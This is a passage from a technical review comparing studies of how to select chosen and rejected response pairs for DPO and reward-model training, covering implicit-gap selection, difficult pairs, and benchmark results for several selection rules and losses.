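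Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) argue in *Instruction Quality Matters* that when the rejected response is trivially poor, the implicit gap quickly becomes large and the pair's weight in DPO falls towards zero. This explains why such a pair stops helping, but not why it would do harm. They rewrote ambiguous prompts so that the model's worst responses were better, and a Llama model's length-controlled win rate rose from 11.9% to 18.8%. But the rewriting also improved the best responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected ones.

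Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random samples and choosing the best of as many as is practical. The worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, not 2, but the table suggests that this makes little difference for most models. With 400 samples per prompt, their rule gave the Llama instruct model a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best and worst of 400. An earlier paper had reported 48.2% for pairing the best and worst of five. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding extreme rejected responses, and the extra sampling added about one percentage point.

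### Pairs the model finds hard

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) argues for using pairs with a small implicit gap in DPO. The implicit gap is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards under a language model. Among correctly ranked pairs, a pair's weight in the DPO update is largest when this gap is zero, which is also when the model is least certain which response is better.

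The gaps were calculated with a Llama model that had already been through DPO, and the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps were used to train other models. The DPO columns give length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, and the reward-model columns give accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset | DPO, smallest gaps | DPO, random 10% | DPO, all pairs | Reward model, smallest gaps | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, all pairs |
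|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected pairs beat random ones every time, by about 1 point for DPO and 1 to 4 points for reward models. For DPO on Skywork, a random tenth of the data also beat the full dataset, so some of the selected pairs' advantage over full training does not come from the gap.

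The "smallest" gaps can be far below zero, because Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap. A pair with a gap of −5, which the selecting model strongly ranks the wrong way round, comes before a pair with a gap of 0.1. If that model ranks at least 10% of pairs contrary to their labels, which is quite likely, every selected pair is one of these. The argument about weights is also indirect, because when DPO begins, the model in training is identical to its reference model, so every implicit gap is zero and every pair has the same weight. A gap calculated with another model is useful only for predicting which pairs will stay hard.

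Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and classed pairs in the other half as difficult if the model had a high loss on them. The same pairs were difficult across runs, for several models and with different training data. When the researchers trained on pairs in order from easy to difficult, performance rose at first and then fell. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60%, in random order, worked about as well as the ordered version, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, their method's win rates were 9% to 16% higher than those of ordinary DPO.

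The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma$ of the signed implicit gap, so ranking pairs by loss is equivalent to ranking them by signed gap. Qi and colleagues train on the pairs that Gao and colleagues would discard first, except that the two groups use different models to calculate the gap.

The choice of scoring model could explain some of the disagreement. Gao's scoring models were trained on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that goes against the pattern in the rest of the data. Qi's came from elsewhere, and some of its disagreements with the labels may reflect things a new model could learn from the dataset. The comparisons also differ, because Qi and colleagues compared their tenth of the data with a random tenth and not with the easiest tenth.

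Wrong labels are an obvious explanation for the harm from difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs, which didn't help, and they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. But many of the labels could still be wrong, because reversing them all helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong, and if the pairs were near-ties, reversing the labels would change almost nothing.

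They suggest instead that difficult pairs exceed the model's ability. Across three Qwen models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for the one with 14 billion. Label noise alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, since the same labels are wrong whatever the model's size, although larger models might tolerate noise better.

### The distance still to go

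The rule from Huang and colleagues subtracts the size of a pair's implicit gap from the size of its score gap under a separate reward model. The difference measures how far the implicit gap still has to move, because the two gaps are equal in the ideal solution to DPO.

Using the half-trained scores from the running example as implicit rewards, A and D have a target gap of 5 and a current gap of 1, so the pair scores 4. A and C have a target gap of 2 and a current gap of 0.1, so they score 1.9. This rule therefore picks A and D, whereas a rule based only on small implicit gaps would pick A and C. Once the model has learned a gap of 4.9 between A and D, their score drops to 0.1 and the rule picks a different pair.

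The balance between the two parts depends on $\beta$, which multiplies the implicit gap. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the rule picks the widest pairs, and as $\beta$ grows large, it picks the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps. The rule also picks the widest pairs at the start of DPO, when every implicit gap is zero.

Huang and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the top 40% of pairs under each measure, and their own measure gave the best results. They also tested a version that kept the signs of the gaps, and so favoured pairs on which the reward model and the language model contradict each other. GPT-4 agreed with fewer of the labels on these pairs than on those selected with the original measure, which is another reason for caution about selecting pairs that a model misranks.

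### Nine selection rules on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between DPO and reward models. Their system, ActiveUltraFeedback, processes prompts in batches of 64 and repeats five steps:

1. Thirty open language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
2. Twenty small networks on top of a frozen reward model predict each answer's score. Their average is the estimate, and their disagreement sets a range of plausible scores around it.
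3. A selection rule picks two answers to each prompt.
4. A large Qwen model rates both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average wins.
5. The twenty networks train on all the comparisons collected so far.

Three of the rules come from research on duelling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to identify the best option or avoid picking bad ones. InfoMax picks the pair whose preference rate is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random plausible score for each answer and picks the answer with the highest score, then redraws the scores until a different answer scores highest. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case result against its strongest rival, then compares it with that rival.

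Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for choosing pairs with wide gaps. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring answer from one random draw and the lowest-scoring from another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one answer's range to the bottom of the other's.

Suppose four answers, E, F, G and H, have these predicted scores and ranges:

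| Answer | Predicted score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| E | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| F | 2.8 | 1.3 to 4.3 |
| G | 0.0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| H | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB both compare E with F, the two likely winners. InfoMax compares G with H, because either could easily be better. DeltaUCB compares F with H, which could be as much as 5.8 apart. DRTS pairs E or F with G or H, depending on the draw.

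The other four rules don't use predicted scores. One picks two answers at random. The UltraFeedback rule samples four answers and pairs the best with a random one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge rate all thirty answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always labels the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as preferred over the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so it doesn't need a judge.

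The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from the UltraFeedback prompts, then trained Tülu 3 8B on it with DPO and, separately, trained a reward model on it from the same starting point. The table orders the rules by the average gap between the chosen and rejected ratings. The DPO column gives the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks, and the last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, both in percentage points.

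| Rule | Chosen rating | Gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Random | 4.52 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
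| MaxMin | 4.93 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

For DPO, the gains are tiny when the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is below about half a point, modest around 1, and large from 1.6 upwards, but they don't grow further as the gap doubles from there. MaxMinLCB and DTS had better chosen answers than most other rules but produced almost no gain, so good chosen answers aren't enough when the rejected ones are nearly as good. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs.

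The DPO gain from DRTS also depends on the mix of models available. It fell from 11.2 to 1.7 points when DRTS could select only from the 15 largest models, but was 9.0 points with just the five largest and five smallest.

### Why the results differ for reward models

DeltaQwen gave the largest gain for DPO and by far the smallest for reward models. On three other sets of prompts, its reward models again gained the least, 9 to 15 points compared with 22 to 36 for random pairs. Its DPO gain was the largest on two of those sets and second to MaxMin's on the third.

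Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the data. Every comparison is between the same two models, so a reward model can get nearly all the labels right by recognizing the larger model's style. That helps little when it scores answers from other models. DPO can do well with the same shortcut, because a language model that learns to write more like a 32-billion-parameter model and less like a 0.6-billion-parameter one will usually write better, even if it hasn't learned what makes an answer good.

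InfoMax has the opposite pattern. It mostly selected answers from small, erratic models. Its pairs barely improved models trained with DPO, but they trained reward models at least as well as random pairs did. A reward model has to score bad and mediocre answers correctly, and these pairs included many such answers. For DPO, the chosen answers were poor examples to imitate and only slightly better than the rejected ones.

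The evidence that wide gaps help is weaker for reward models than for DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 3 and 6 points in the table, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences under 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. But when they repeated these two rules with five random seeds, the average gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs. They also tuned each active rule separately for DPO and for reward models. There may still be some real benefit, because DeltaUCB led random pairs by an average of about 4 points across all four sets of prompts. The DPO results held up much better, averaging 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB over five seeds.

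Even the advantage for DPO depends partly on the loss. The researchers repeated the training with SimPO and with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting to preferences that never vary. These are the average gains in percentage points:

| Rule | Gap | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTS | 0.27 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.94 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
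| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| MaxMin | 3.32 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 |

With SimPO, pairs about 1 point apart did as well as pairs nearly 3 points apart, so the large advantage of wide pairs under DPO is partly due to DPO itself or the settings used for it here. Close pairs were riskier, though. After IPO training on InfoMax's pairs, the model solved almost none of the benchmark's grade-school maths problems, down from 76% before training.

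### One curve or several

Most of these results could come from a single curve, with the studies covering different parts of it. The gain from DPO would be close to zero for near-ties, rise steeply as the gap becomes clear, stay roughly flat over a wide range, and fall a little when the rejected response is extremely bad.

| Study | What the gap measures | Scored by | Where gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
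| Geng and colleagues | Difference between two models' average ratings, 1 to 5 | GPT-4o | About 0.55 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Winner's rating minus loser's, 1 to 5 | Qwen 3 235B | Between 1.0 and 1.6 |
| Pan and colleagues | Difference in reward-model score | Skywork 27B | Probably below 1.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Standard deviations of reward for the prompt | ArmoRM | About 2.7 for the Llama models |

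The first two scales are calculated differently, though they look the same. Geng and colleagues subtract one model's average from another's, so pairs in which the smaller model wrote the better response lower the gap. Melikidze and colleagues let the judge pick the winner each time, so every gap is positive. Suppose the gaps between two models' responses are normally distributed with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1. If a judge picked each winner, the average gap would be 0.92, and even two equally good models would have an average gap of 0.80. Much of the difference between 0.55 and 1.0 or more could therefore come from how the two teams calculated the gap.

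The quality of the chosen response has a separate effect. This effect was large in Pan's experiments, but Geng and colleagues found that better chosen responses made little further difference once they were as good as the model's own. Both teams trained the same Tülu model, but Pan's gains of 7.1 to 8.7 points are for AlpacaEval alone. Better chosen responses added about 2 points on average on the other three benchmarks in that experiment, which is closer to Geng's result over 11 benchmarks.

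The results on implicit gaps don't belong on this curve, because a pair can have a wide gap in quality and an implicit gap of zero. Huang and colleagues deliberately look for such pairs. Qi's and Gao's findings conflict on what to do with pairs that some model gets wrong, and no measurement of the true gap in those pairs is available to resolve the conflict.

We also don't know how well any of the scoring models measures quality. On AlpacaEval, the judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with people 62.7% of the time. They also labelled pairs with a Skywork reward model that scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, against 74.4% for their judge, but the language models trained on its labels were significantly worse. The benchmark scores are also hard to compare. Four of the teams started from the same Tülu model but reported AlpacaEval 2 scores of 12.7%, 12.2%, 8.3% and 2.6% for it before any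 preference training.
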